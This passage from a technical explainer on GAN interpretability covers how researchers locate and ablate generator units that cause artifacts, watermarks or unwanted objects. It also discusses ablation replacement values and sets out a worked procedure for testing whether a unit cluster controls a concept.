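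A unit can also score badly without causing artifacts. If it is most active on an unusual kind of building, its 10,000 images will differ from the average photograph even if they are all flawless. Tousi, Jeong and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks*, found a possible example in a church generator. Unit 134 in layer 6 had the fifth-worst FID of 512 units, but the images where it was most active looked natural.

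### Automatic correction

Tousi and colleagues instead trained a classifier to recognise faults. They labelled 2,000 generated images by hand as normal or faulty. A face was faulty if, for example, the hair merged with the background or the neck was missing, and a bedroom was faulty if it had no bed. They found faults in 38.7% of the faces, 40.9% of the bedrooms and 16.8% of the churches that their Progressive GANs produced.

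The discriminator's scores for normal and faulty images overlapped too much to separate the two, so it could not replace this work. The overlap also makes the scores a doubtful measure of whether an edited image looks realistic.

#### From faulty images to faulty units

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train the classifier to sort images into faulty, normal and real ones. It consists of an existing image classifier, which stays unchanged, and one new layer.
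2. Apply Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image with the most influence on a classifier's decision. The highlighted area serves as a mask of the fault, so nobody has to outline faults by hand.
3. Mark the positions where each unit's activity is in its top 0.5%.
4. Compute the IoU between the marked positions and the mask, and average it over all faulty images.

The result is the unit's *defective score*:

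$$\mathrm{DS}_u = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\frac{|A_u(x) \cap L(x)|}{|A_u(x) \cup L(x)|}$$

Here *X* is the set of faulty images, *A<sub>u</sub>*(*x*) is the marked area of unit *u* in image *x*, and *L*(*x*) is the mask. This is close to dissection with "fault" as the concept. But the mask shows only which area influenced the classifier, and that area may include things that are not faulty.

#### Correcting several layers

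Ablating the 20 units with the highest scores in layer 6 removed some faults, such as a shadow over a church, but not others. Tousi and colleagues therefore developed *sequential correction*, which weakens units in several layers. After computing each layer from 1 to 6, the method takes the 20% of units with the highest scores and multiplies their feature maps by

$$\lambda\,(1-\mathrm{DS}_u)$$

with *λ* = 0.9 and the scores rescaled to between 0 and 1. A unit with a rescaled score of 0.2 keeps 72% of its strength, one with 0.8 keeps 18%, and one with 1 keeps nothing. The generator computes the next layer from the weakened maps, and the method then corrects that layer too. In a layer with 512 units, this affects about 102 of them, but most keep some of their activity.

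Tousi and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 faulty images from each generator. The table shows the FID, with 1,000 real images for comparison.

| Images | Churches | Faces | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, no correction | 46.95 | 36.16 | 61.17 |
| Random units ablated | 53.43 | 42.10 | 67.46 |
| Units with the worst individual FID ablated | 40.66 | 44.37 | 48.48 |
| Units with the highest defective scores ablated in layer 6 | 32.82 | 35.40 | 44.93 |
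| Sequential correction | 23.96 | 34.71 | 40.71 |
| Normal images, no correction | 22.37 | 29.80 | 29.15 |

Sequential correction gives the best results for all three generators, but the benefit varies. It closes 94% of the gap between faulty and normal images for churches, 64% for bedrooms and only 23% for faces. A set of 1,000 images is small for computing FID, so the gain of 1.45 points for faces is weak evidence on its own.

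People saw a clearer improvement when they judged 500 corrected images from each generator. They considered 96% of the faces, 86% of the churches and 96% of the bedrooms better than before, but only about half of the images (53%, 55% and 47%) now counted as normal.

#### A fault that the ranking missed

In one image, parts of a church had an unnatural texture. Ablating the 20 units with the worst FID did not remove it, nor did ablating the 20 with the highest defective scores, because neither set included all the units responsible. Tousi and colleagues then selected by hand 15 units related to the texture, and ablating these repaired the image.

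To recognise such units, they generated 20,000 images and, for each unit, found the 20 in which it was most active. They averaged the feature maps of those 20 images and generated a picture from the average, which shows what the images have in common. Several units produced pictures with the same fault.

The defective score probably missed some of these units because it averages over all kinds of fault. A unit with an IoU of 0.5 for a fault in 2% of the images scores only 0.01, while a unit that overlaps slightly with every fault, with an IoU of 0.05, scores 0.05. Ranking units separately for each kind of fault would avoid this, but people would have to sort the faulty images by type.

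Ablating more units is not a good alternative. In one church image, it shrank a stain in the top right corner but also degraded the trees and the building. In all three generators, the FID rose more and more steeply as Tousi and colleagues ablated more units in layer 6. It also rose sharply when they continued the correction into later layers, up to layer 9 or 12.

#### Side effects and other generators

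Some corrections changed more than the fault. In several portraits, correcting a faulty background also removed the person's glasses. Tousi and colleagues suspect that the classifier had learned to associate glasses with faults. Other corrections changed the structure of a church or the angle of a face.

To limit such changes, they also tried multiplying the activity at each position by 1 minus the image's mask value there. A position with a mask value of 0.8 keeps 20% of its activity, and one outside the mask keeps all of it. This protects the rest of the picture, but it requires a new mask for every image instead of a permanent change to the generator.

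StyleGAN2 needs a separate mask for each image because its styles change the weights from one image to the next. For 100 faulty StyleGAN2 faces, the FID fell only from 117.91 to 113.08. For U-Net GAN, it fell from 145.15 to 143.85. With so few images, these differences are too small to show that the method works on either generator.

### Recognising faults without labels

Two later papers from the same group find faults without hand-labelled images or a classifier. Both examine single cells of a feature map, which they call neurons, instead of whole units.

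#### Cells that are active only briefly

Jeong, Han and Choi (2021), in *An Unsupervised Way to Understand Artifact Generating Internal Units*, varied one number of the latent vector at a time and observed how a cell's value changed. In one portrait, a cell at the mouth stayed active over a wide range of latent vectors, while a cell in a faulty red background was active only in a narrow range. They call cells of the second kind *locally activated*.

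To measure this, they look for the nearest point on each side where the cell's value reaches zero, and fit a curve through these two points and the current value. Suppose the value is *h*, and it reaches zero when the latent number rises by *p* or falls by *q*. The curvature score then simplifies to

$$C = -\frac{h}{pq}$$

A cell with the value 6 that reaches zero after a rise of 2 or a fall of 3 has a curvature of −6/6 = −1. A cell with the same value that reaches zero after a rise of 20 or a fall of 10 has a much flatter peak, with a curvature of −6/200 = −0.03. If the value does not reach zero within 30 in either direction, the calculation uses the end of that range. The final score is the average over all the numbers in the latent vector.

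Jeong and colleagues suggest that training explains why cells activated by a narrow range of latent vectors are linked to faults. If a cell lowers the discriminator's realism score for images, training reduces the cell's activity, so fewer latent vectors activate it. A cell that training has not fully suppressed can still produce a fault when one of the remaining vectors activates it. They derive this for a simplified network and call the full explanation an open question.

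To test the score, the researchers generated 10,000 images per generator and selected the 1,000 with the highest total curvature in layer 4. They then weakened the 100 units with the highest average curvature in each layer up to layer 4. The table shows the *realism score*, which compares each image's features with those of similar real photographs. A higher score means a more realistic image.

| Generator | Random images | High-curvature images | The same images after correction |
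|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive GAN, bedrooms | 1.028 | 1.017 | 1.002 |
| Progressive GAN, churches | 1.036 | 1.012 | 1.000 |
| Progressive GAN, faces | 1.076 | 1.011 | 1.018 |
| StyleGAN2, cars | 1.066 | 1.044 | 1.061 |
| StyleGAN2, cats | 1.048 | 1.027 | 1.047 |
| StyleGAN2, horses | 1.056 | 1.053 | 1.054 |
| StyleGAN2, faces | 1.075 | 1.069 | 1.097 |

The correction made bedrooms and churches from the Progressive GAN worse, although their FID had improved the most with the trained classifier. Jeong and colleagues suggest that severe faults need a more sophisticated method. For horses, the score did not identify the worse images. Images with the lowest curvature had a realism score of 1.046, compared with 1.053 for those with the highest curvature.

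The method is also slow. Scoring one StyleGAN2 image took 26 seconds on a consumer graphics card, so 10,000 images would take about three days.

#### Cells that are rarely active

*Can We Find Neurons that Cause Unrealistic Images in Deep Generative Networks?* (2022) uses a simpler measure. Choi, Chang and Choi generate 30,000 images and count how often each cell is active, meaning above zero. When the generator makes a new image, they go layer by layer through the early part of the network and set to zero every active cell that was active in at most 30% of those images.

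They labelled 10,000 StyleGAN2 faces by hand to evaluate the correction, which does not itself use the labels. About 1,300 of the faces were faulty. The table shows the FID of these faces after corrections in three early layers, with feature maps from 4×4 to 16×16.

| Active cells set to zero | FID |
|---|---|
| None | 48.9 |
| Those active in at most 10% of images | 40.3 |
| Those active in at most 30% | 29.6 |
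| Those active in at most 50% | 38.5 |
| Those active in at most 70% | 277.7 |
| A random 30% | 178.0 |

A limit of 30% gave the best result, while 70% destroyed the faces. Extending the correction to one more layer raised the FID from 29.6 to 39.2. Choi and colleagues chose the best limit and layers using the same 1,300 images, so the result on new images may be slightly worse. In selected examples, the method also removed distorted hands from portraits and watermarks from pictures of cats and churches.

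However, a rarely active cell may simply produce something rare. The 2,000 faces with the most such cells were less realistic as a group but more varied than the 2,000 with the fewest. Recall, which measures how much of the variety of real photographs a set covers, was 0.48 for the first group and 0.22 for the second. Removing the cells may therefore make the faces more alike.

The labels do not capture this loss. Choi and colleagues counted a face as faulty if it was distorted or if the image contained a strange object resembling a hat, a hand or a microphone, so a correction that removed every unusual object would score well. They also expect the method to work best on closely aligned images such as portraits, because cats and churches vary more and drawing them depends on the generator's less active cells.

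### Marking the fault in an image

*An Interactive Tuning Method for Generator Networks Trained by GAN* (Zhou and Yamaguchi, 2022) presents a tool for removing visible faults from generated images. The user scribbles over the unwanted part of an image, and the tool ranks the units by their relevance to that region and lists the top ones as switches. The user turns units off and sees the new image at once. The whole process usually takes less than five minutes.

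#### Ranking the units

The tool shrinks the marked region to the size of the feature map and takes either the maximum or the mean of each unit's values inside it. The user can also mark a second region to protect. If *r*<sub>1</sub> is the unit's relevance to the unwanted region and *r*<sub>2</sub> its relevance to the protected one, its new score is

$$r = r_1 - \max(r_2, 0)$$

The table shows four units, with a stain that covers four cells and a lamp that the user wants to keep. The protected score uses the maximum in both regions.

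| Unit | Values in the stain | Maximum | Mean | Maximum in the lamp | Protected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 1, 0, 0 | 9 | 2.5 | 8 | 9 − 8 = 1 |
| B | 6, 5, 5, 4 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| C | 7, 3, 2, 0 | 7 | 3 | −2 | 7 − 0 = 7 |
| D | 3, 2, 2, 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 − 0 = 3 |

The order is A, C, B, D when ranked by the maximum and B, C, A, D when ranked by the mean, because B is active throughout the stain and A is active in only one cell. Zhou and Yamaguchi found that the maximum is usually effective for small objects and that the mean is also useful for stains and textures.

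Protecting the lamp changes the order to C, B, D, A. Unit A drops from first to last because it is almost as active in the lamp as in the stain. Without the zero in the formula, C would score 7 − (−2) = 9, gaining two points just for having negative values in the lamp.

The ranking is based on activity, so, like dissection, it does not prove that a unit produces the stain. It also uses raw values, so a unit with high values everywhere ranks high for any region. The switches compensate for both problems by letting the user see what each ablation does. Zhou and Yamaguchi warn that the top-ranked unit is often not the right one, especially in StyleGAN2, where removing an object usually requires ablating several units.

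#### Objects, stains and patterns

They tested the tool on a Progressive GAN and a StyleGAN2 trained on bedrooms. They removed small, strange objects from two StyleGAN2 images by ablating eight units for one and six for the other, mostly in layers 5 to 7. In the Progressive GAN, ablating 11 units in layers 2 to 8 removed a stain, along with similar stains in images made from other latent vectors.

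Larger regions were harder to edit. Removing a pattern from a bedcover in StyleGAN2 required ablating 20 units in layers 5 to 11, which also changed the bedcover's colours and wrinkles. Similar patterns disappeared from other bedrooms, which is useful if the patterns are a fault but not if a user wants to change only one bedcover.

In another image, removing an object also removed a bedside table and a lamp. After the user marked these as protected, the tool suggested a different set of units that removed only the unwanted object. The first edit used eight units and the second nine, with four in common.

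Unit 349 in layer 2 of the Progressive GAN was ablated in the edits for stains. It was also one of only two units ablated in an edit that accidentally removed a bedside table and a bed throw. Ablating it permanently to prevent stains could therefore affect furniture in other bedrooms.

#### Changing colours

For colour edits, the tool uses *Deep Taylor Decomposition*, because a unit's activity does not show which colour it contributes. The user selects the red, green or blue channel of the marked region. Starting from those output values, the method works back through the network layer by layer, dividing the relevance of each value among the values that produced it. In the simplest case, if one unit adds 6 to a red value and another adds 2, the first gets three quarters of the relevance.

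The relevant units were close to the output, as one would expect for colour. One edit in the Progressive GAN used the blue channel and ablated a single unit in layer 11. Another used the green channel and ablated five units in layer 12.

Ablation gives limited control because it cannot set the amount of colour. Zhou and Yamaguchi say the result is hard to predict from the chosen channel. Scaling the same units would allow gradual changes, but their tool does not offer this.

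#### Watermarks and captions

StyleGAN2 trained on cat photographs also learned to imitate their watermarks and captions. Zhou and Yamaguchi marked the watermark in one image and removed it by ablating two units, one in layer 4 and one in layer 5. Ablating a single unit in layer 2 removed the caption. Ablating all three units removed both, and also removed watermarks and captions from other images.

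They conclude that people could train generators on watermarked photographs and remove the marks afterwards. The evidence is too limited for such a general claim. They show only selected pictures, and don't count the remaining watermarks, measure image quality or use independent judges. They acknowledge that the edited generator may not produce satisfactory images from every latent vector.

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* (2020), a paper on changing a generator's weights, examines 1,000 church images from a StyleGAN2 generator, where watermarks appear in the middle or as text at the bottom. The researchers marked the text in ten images and found the 60 units whose activity correlated most strongly with it. Bau's lecture slides, *Rewriting Generative Networks* (2020), show two watermark units, numbers 304 and 234 in layer 5.

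| Edit | Visible watermarks in the middle | Visible text at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units ablated | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units ablated | 0 | 4 |
| Weights changed in one direction | 0 | 0 |

Ablating the first 30 units removed every mark in the middle and most of the text at the bottom. Ablating 30 more removed only two more pieces of text and began to alter the churches. Ablating three units was enough for the cats, but the two results are hard to compare because nobody counted the marks that remained on the cats.

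The last row comes from a more selective edit, which changes the weights of one layer without retraining the generator on photographs. If **k** is the list of unit values at a position and *W* contains the weights, the layer normally computes *W***k**. The edited layer computes

$$(W + \boldsymbol{\Lambda}\mathbf{d}^{\top})\,\mathbf{k} = W\mathbf{k} + \boldsymbol{\Lambda}\,(\mathbf{d}\cdot\mathbf{k})$$

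The list **d** determines where the edit applies, and **Λ** determines what it adds to the output. Suppose two units have the values **k** = (3, 1) at a watermark and **k** = (2, 2) on a wall. With **d** = (1, −1), **d**·**k** is 2 at the watermark and 0 on the wall, so the edit changes only the watermark, while ablating the first unit would change both.

The researchers determined **d** from the ten marked images. To find **Λ**, they used one image from which ablating 30 units had removed the watermark, and adjusted the weights to reproduce that result. The weight change then removed the watermark from other images more precisely than ablation did.

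### A fault that moves when units are ablated

The original StyleGAN often produces round blobs. In *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, Tan, Wen and Yang (2021) found them in nearly all of its faces. When they ablated the unit in an 8×8 layer that was most active at the blob, the blob moved to another part of the image. It moved again when they ablated the most active unit at the new position. Ablating units in a 128×128 layer changed the blob's colour or texture but left it in place.

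They blame *instance normalisation*, a step in which StyleGAN subtracts each feature map's average and divides the result by its standard deviation. If a share *α* of the cells has the same high value and the rest are close to zero, the high cells end up with the value

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

A facial feature that covers 10% of the map gets a value of 3. A blob that covers 4 of the 1,024 cells in a 32×32 map gets a value of about 16. The normalisation therefore amplifies small regions the most. The result does not depend on the original height of the peak, so scaling the whole map down before this step would not help.

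Random noise determines where the blob starts. When Tan and colleagues kept the latent vector and changed only the noise, the face stayed nearly the same but the blob moved. Ablating one unit allows a peak in another to produce the blob instead. Tan and colleagues' solution is a different normalisation, which combines StyleGAN's with the pixelwise version from the Progressive GAN. StyleGAN2 avoids the problem by using demodulation instead. Either solution requires training a new generator.

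### Choosing a method by the kind of fault

Before changing the generator, it helps to check whether the fault appears in many images, because a single bad image is easier to discard. Another option is to change the latent vector. *A Survey on Leveraging Pre-trained Generative Adversarial Networks for Image Editing* (2022) describes a method by Shen and colleagues, who used 4,000 bad images to find a boundary between good and bad latent vectors. Moving a latent vector towards the good side suppresses the fault and leaves the generator unchanged.

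For recurring faults, the choice depends mainly on what the fault looks like.

| Fault | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One recognisable stain or texture | Look at each unit's most active images and pick the artifact units by hand | Missing some of the units responsible |
| Many different faults | Automatic correction with a trained classifier | Missing rare faults, or removing harmless things such as glasses |
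| Many different faults in portraits, with no labels available | Set rarely active cells to zero | Less variety |
| A small unwanted object | Mark it and rank units by their maximum, with nearby objects protected | Removing the same object where it belongs |
| A watermark or caption | Mark it and ablate a few units, then try a weight change if traces remain | Altering the main subject if too many units are ablated |
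| The wrong colour in one area | Deep Taylor Decomposition and units near the output | An unpredictable amount of change |
| Round blobs in the original StyleGAN | Use a generator with a different normalisation | The cost of training, if no suitable generator exists |

Missing parts are a separate problem because ablation can only remove things. Ablating the top 20 units in one layer did not close the hole in the church wall. Later layers sometimes fill a gap plausibly, but a bedroom without a bed needs its bed units to be more active. Insertion is the natural operation to try, although these studies did not test it as a repair.

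## How edits fail and how to check them

A picture edited to remove its windows can look convincing even if the claim behind the edit is wrong. Such a claim can be wrong in at least six ways.

| Problem | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A unit serves several concepts | The edit also changes things unrelated to the unit's label | Group the images where the unit is most active, and run the edit on images without the target object |
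| Many units share a concept | The object only shrinks, or nothing happens | Ablate larger sets, and try insertion or scaling up |
| The change spills onto other objects | The images before and after differ outside the target object | Measure every other class and the pixels outside the object |
| The edit forces values outside the normal range | Sudden changes or visible faults at strong settings | Record the normal values and vary the strength gradually |
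| Someone named a cluster from a few chosen pictures | The effect weakens or changes in new images | Test the name on new, unselected images |
| The segmentation model mislabels edited images | Pixel counts disagree with what people see | Label a sample of edited images by hand |

If ablating units leaves an object in place, the units may be unrelated to the object, or other units may compensate for their loss. For example, if two units can each produce the same tree, the tree may remain when only one is ablated. One operation is therefore not enough to test a cluster. Ablating one church cluster had little effect, but scaling it by 5 changed the building.

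Training also affects how widely a network spreads a function across its units. In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit and colleagues trained small digit classifiers with 200 hidden units and removed the 40 that contributed most. Accuracy fell to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but only to 50% in those trained without one. A set of 20 units that works in one generator may therefore be too small in another.

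### Units that serve several concepts

If a unit is active on both windows and mirrors, its best-matching label leaves one of them out. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find and check several labels per unit, in image classifiers rather than GANs.

The researchers take the 20 images that activate a unit most, crop each to the most active patch, and cluster the patches. A model that compares images with text proposes labels for each cluster. A text-to-image model then draws pictures of each proposed concept, and the researchers calculate the *activation rate*, the share of these pictures that activate the unit above a level it exceeds on only 1% of ordinary images. For one unit, the label "curly dense coat" had an activation rate of 0.98, while "small round beards" had a rate of 0.26 and was probably wrong.

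On one classifier, the labels had an average activation rate of 86.3%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier method. Part of this advantage comes from discarding labels with below-average rates before computing the average. Without that step, the average was 72.9%, still higher than the earlier method's. But a high rate does not show what in the picture activates the unit, because a picture of a curly coat, for example, usually includes the rest of the dog.

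A generator doesn't take pictures as input, so this test needs adapting. One could collect generated images that contain windows, count how often the unit is strongly active at the window, and then do the same for mirrors.

#### Splitting a unit

*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) goes further and splits a unit into subunits, one for each concept. It also uses models that analyse images, such as DINOv2, rather than GANs. Before the activation function, a unit's value is a weighted sum of values from the previous layer, so if different concepts activate the unit through different earlier units, the method can assign the weights to separate subunits.

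Suppose a unit reads three earlier units with weights of 2, 1 and 3.

| | Earlier unit 1 | Earlier unit 2 | Earlier unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions at a window | 8 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Contributions at a mirror | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Weights of the window subunit | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| Weights of the mirror subunit | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | – |

The method clusters the contributions from the images where the unit is most active. It gives each weight to the concept that clearly relies on it most and divides the remaining weights equally. The subunits' weights add up to the original weights, so together the subunits produce exactly the original value. For example, if the earlier units have the values 4, 1 and 3 and the weights are 2, 1 and 3, the original unit gets 8 + 1 + 9 = 18. The window subunit gets 8 + 0.5 = 8.5 and the mirror subunit gets 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, which add up to 18.

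A more common method is to train an extra network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to rewrite a layer's values as combinations of a larger number of features, only a few of which are active at once. This reconstruction is approximate, so replacing the layer's values with it can change the network's output.

Splitting a generator unit could be useful because a user could ablate the window subunit and leave the mirror subunit on. However, the method separates concepts by what activates the unit, not by how the unit affects the image. If the same earlier units activate it for both windows and mirrors, and other units in its own layer determine which one appears, splitting would not separate the two concepts.

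### Choosing the ablation value

Ablating a unit means replacing its value, and the GAN experiments replaced it with zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a paper on language models, points out that zero is arbitrary, since there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for a network. Researchers also use the unit's mean value or, in *resampling*, its value on another input.

The table shows a unit with the values 4, 5 and 6 at the same position in three images. The next layer multiplies them by 2.

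| Replacement | Values in the three images | Contributions to the next unit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 5, 6 | 8, 10, 12 |
| Zero | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Mean | 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Value from another image | 6, 4, 5 | 12, 8, 10 |

Each value is the mean plus a deviation, here −1, 0 or 1. As *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains for language models, setting a unit to zero removes both parts, while setting it to its mean removes only the deviation. Only the deviation differs between the images, so only it can carry information about what is in each one. Setting this unit to zero also lowers the next unit's sum by 10 on average, which could change the picture even if the unit is unrelated to its content.

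Zero is sometimes a better replacement value than the mean. If a unit has the value 8 at 5% of positions and zero everywhere else, zero is its normal inactive state, and its mean is 0.4, a value it never takes. This may be why Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting units to their mean damaged image classifiers more than setting them to zero. Those classifiers used ReLU, which makes zero a common value.

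#### Removing information and adding false information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes two effects that replacing an activation can have. *Deletion* removes information that the network needs, while *spoofing* adds false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or receives contradictory signals. In a generator, a replacement value might delete a window and might also make later layers treat the wall as sky.

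To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that harms the model least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\bigl(M(x,a),\, M(x)\bigr)$$

Here *M*(*x*) is the model's normal output for input *x*, *M*(*x*, *a*) is its output when the component has the value *a*, and *L* measures the difference. They tested this on GPT-2-small, a language model, using a task where it had to complete a sentence with the correct name. For the median component, the effect of using the best constant was 11.1% of the effect of using zero, 33.0% of that of using the mean, and 17.7% of that of resampling. Most of the damage from using zero therefore came from the replacement value, not the missing information.

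This constant is not directly suitable for removing objects, because the value that changes the picture least would also tend to preserve the windows. One could instead look for the value that removes the windows while changing the rest of the picture least.

#### How much the choice matters

Studies of language models differ on how much the replacement value matters. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), replacing five components with zero reduced performance on maths problems by 40.6%, while replacing them with the mean reduced it by 36.3%. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) found that using the mean gave more variable results than using zero, and therefore used zero.

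*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) likely explains when the choice matters. In five models whose units had means close to zero, the two methods gave almost the same pattern of results, with correlations of 0.988 to 0.999. In GPT-2, where the means were often far from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

A unit's usual value is worth checking before ablating the unit. If that value is far from zero, running the edit once with zero and once with the mean shows whether the result depends on the replacement value. To remove an object from a generated image, the mean over positions without the object is probably better than the overall mean, which includes the unit's activity where the object appears.

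#### Normal values in abnormal combinations

Replacing a value with another normal one can still create a combination that the network never produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with two units whose values always lie within a circle of radius 1. Image A might give (1, 0) and image B (0, 1). Combining the first value from A with the second from B gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

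An abnormal combination of unit values is harmless if the next layer responds to it as it would to a normal one. For example, if the next layer only adds two values, changing (3, 2) to (4, 1) has no effect. But an abnormal combination can activate a pathway that the network does not normally use. The edit may then produce the expected result for the wrong reason, or cause a change that appears only in other images.

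### Single units or directions

Another objection is that single units are the wrong thing to study. A network may represent a concept as a *direction*, meaning a combination of values across units. A layer can then represent more concepts than it has units, which researchers call *superposition*, and most units will help represent several concepts.

Suppose "window" at strength 1 adds 1 to both unit A and unit B, while "door" at strength 1 adds 1 to A and subtracts 1 from B. A position with "window" at strength 3 and "door" at strength 2 has the values A = 5 and B = 1.

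| Edit | Values of A and B | Amount of window | Amount of door |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ablate A | 0, 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Remove the window direction | 2, −2 | 0 | 2 |

Ablating unit A reduces the window but also destroys the door. Removing the window direction leaves the door intact, even though neither unit A nor unit B is a window unit.

Morcos and colleagues provide some evidence against relying on single units. They measured how selective each unit of an image classifier was:

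$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here *μ*<sub>max</sub> is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and *μ*<sub>rest</sub> is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, a unit's selectivity had almost no correlation (0.095) with the damage from ablating it. In networks trained on small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating more selective units tended to do less damage.

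But Morcos and colleagues measured the damage over all classes together, which can hide a large effect on one class. The ski-resort test by Bau and colleagues reduced accuracy for that scene almost to chance, but accuracy over all 365 kinds of scene fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they repeated the test for every kind of scene, accuracy for the affected scene fell to 53.0% on average.

These units were chosen by their effect, so the result does not prove that units matching a concept are important. The tree experiment in the generator is better evidence, because ablating units chosen only for matching trees removed just over half of the tree pixels and left the buildings intact. In the original work on classifiers, units also matched far more concepts than random mixtures of units did.

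None of this shows that units are better than well-chosen directions. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, a weight change that acts along one direction removed watermarks more precisely than ablating units did. A fair test would compare 20 units with 20 directions, adjust both edits until they remove the same share of the trees, and measure which changes the rest of the picture less. Units are a practical way to edit some objects, but the generator may not organise its concepts by unit.

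### Checking a cluster step by step

In this invented example, an algorithm has found a cluster of 20 units in a 512-unit layer of a GAN that generates pictures of bedrooms. Someone has looked at a few edited pictures and says that the cluster controls windows.

#### 1. Fix the claim and the metric

The claim that a cluster of units "controls windows" needs measurable thresholds to be testable. For example, ablating the cluster should remove at least half of the window pixels from bedrooms with windows, change the area of every other class except walls by no more than 5%, and raise FID by no more than 2 points. Wall area can change more because walls fill the space where the windows were.

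Writing down the measure before the test prevents people from choosing whichever one gives the best result. The segmentation model will count the pixels, and a person will check a sample.

#### 2. Find the units on one set of images and test them on another

The researchers use 2,000 latent vectors to find the cluster and 2,000 new ones to test it. Of the new images, 1,200 contain windows. Ablating the cluster removes 68% of the window pixels in the first set of images but only 61% in the second. The first figure is too high partly because the researchers chose this cluster for its good results on those images.

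*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* splits the data the same way, using 500 sentence pairs to find units and another 500 to test them. If researchers change the cluster after seeing the test results, they need a third set.

#### 3. Compare with random sets

Ablating each of 200 random sets of 20 units from the same layer removes 6% of the window pixels on average and 19% at most, compared with 61% for the cluster. If the cluster were another random set, it would have a 1 in 201 chance of having the largest effect of the 201 sets.

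The random sets should also be about as active as the selected units, since ablating units that are nearly always inactive changes little. Bau and colleagues used a random set as a control in their artifact experiment. The syntax study shows why this control is necessary. Setting the selected units to their mean reduced performance by 7.88%, but doing the same to random units reduced it by 5.82%, so most of the drop was not specific to the selected units.

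#### 4. Vary the scaling factor

The researchers record the level that each unit normally exceeds at only 0.1% of positions, then scale the cluster by different factors.

| Scaling factor | Window area, with the original as 100 | Values above the normal level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 72 | 0% |
| 1 | 100 | 0.1% |
| 1.5 | 122 | 2% |
| 2 | 138 | 6% |
| 5 | 64 | 41% |

The windows grow steadily as the factor rises from 0 to 2, which supports the claim that the cluster contributes to windows. They shrink at a factor of 5, but many values are then far outside the normal range, so this result is weak evidence about the cluster's usual function.

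The researchers also replace each unit's value with its mean over positions without windows. This removes 57% of the window pixels, close to the 61% removed by setting the units to zero, so the result does not depend much on the ablation value.

#### 5. Measure the target and everything else

The next table shows the average share of the picture that each class covers in the 1,200 test images with windows.

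| Class | Before | After | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window | 8.0% | 3.1% | −61% |
| Curtain | 6.0% | 3.9% | −35% |
| Painting | 2.0% | 3.7% | +85% |
| Wall | 32.0% | 37.1% | +16% |
| Bed | 25.0% | 24.8% | −1% |
| Everything else | 27.0% | 27.4% | +1% |

FID rises by only 0.9 points, but the curtains shrink by 35%, so the claim fails. The paintings also appear to grow by 85%. To check this, a person labels the original and edited versions of 200 images by hand, without knowing which is which.

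According to these labels, windows cover 7.8% of the picture before the edit and 4.2% after it, a reduction of 46%. The segmentation model labelled some faded windows as paintings, so the true reduction may be smaller, although 200 images are too few to be certain.

The researchers also run the edit on the 800 test images without windows. Mirrors lose 30% of their area in these images, so the cluster seems to help generate mirrors as well. The table above could not show this because it covers only bedrooms with windows.

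*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a much more selective effect in a language model. Setting the units for one type of task to their mean values reduced accuracy on that type by 6.2 percentage points on average, but by only 0.6 points on other types. The researchers shuffled the task labels 10,000 times and found that the probability of such a large difference by chance was below 0.0001.

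#### 6. Report the failures

An edit can affect some images much more than others, which an average doesn't show. Here the average reduction in window pixels is 61%, but 660 of the 1,200 images lose more than 80% of their window pixels and 180 lose less than 10%. Most of those 180 show windows at night, while the images used to name the cluster all showed windows in daylight.

The report on this cluster should include these counts and a random selection of edited images, and state that the original claim failed. A narrower claim would be that ablating the cluster removes many daylit windows, often along with part of their curtains, and also affects mirrors. Since this claim comes from the test images, it needs to be tested on new latent vectors.
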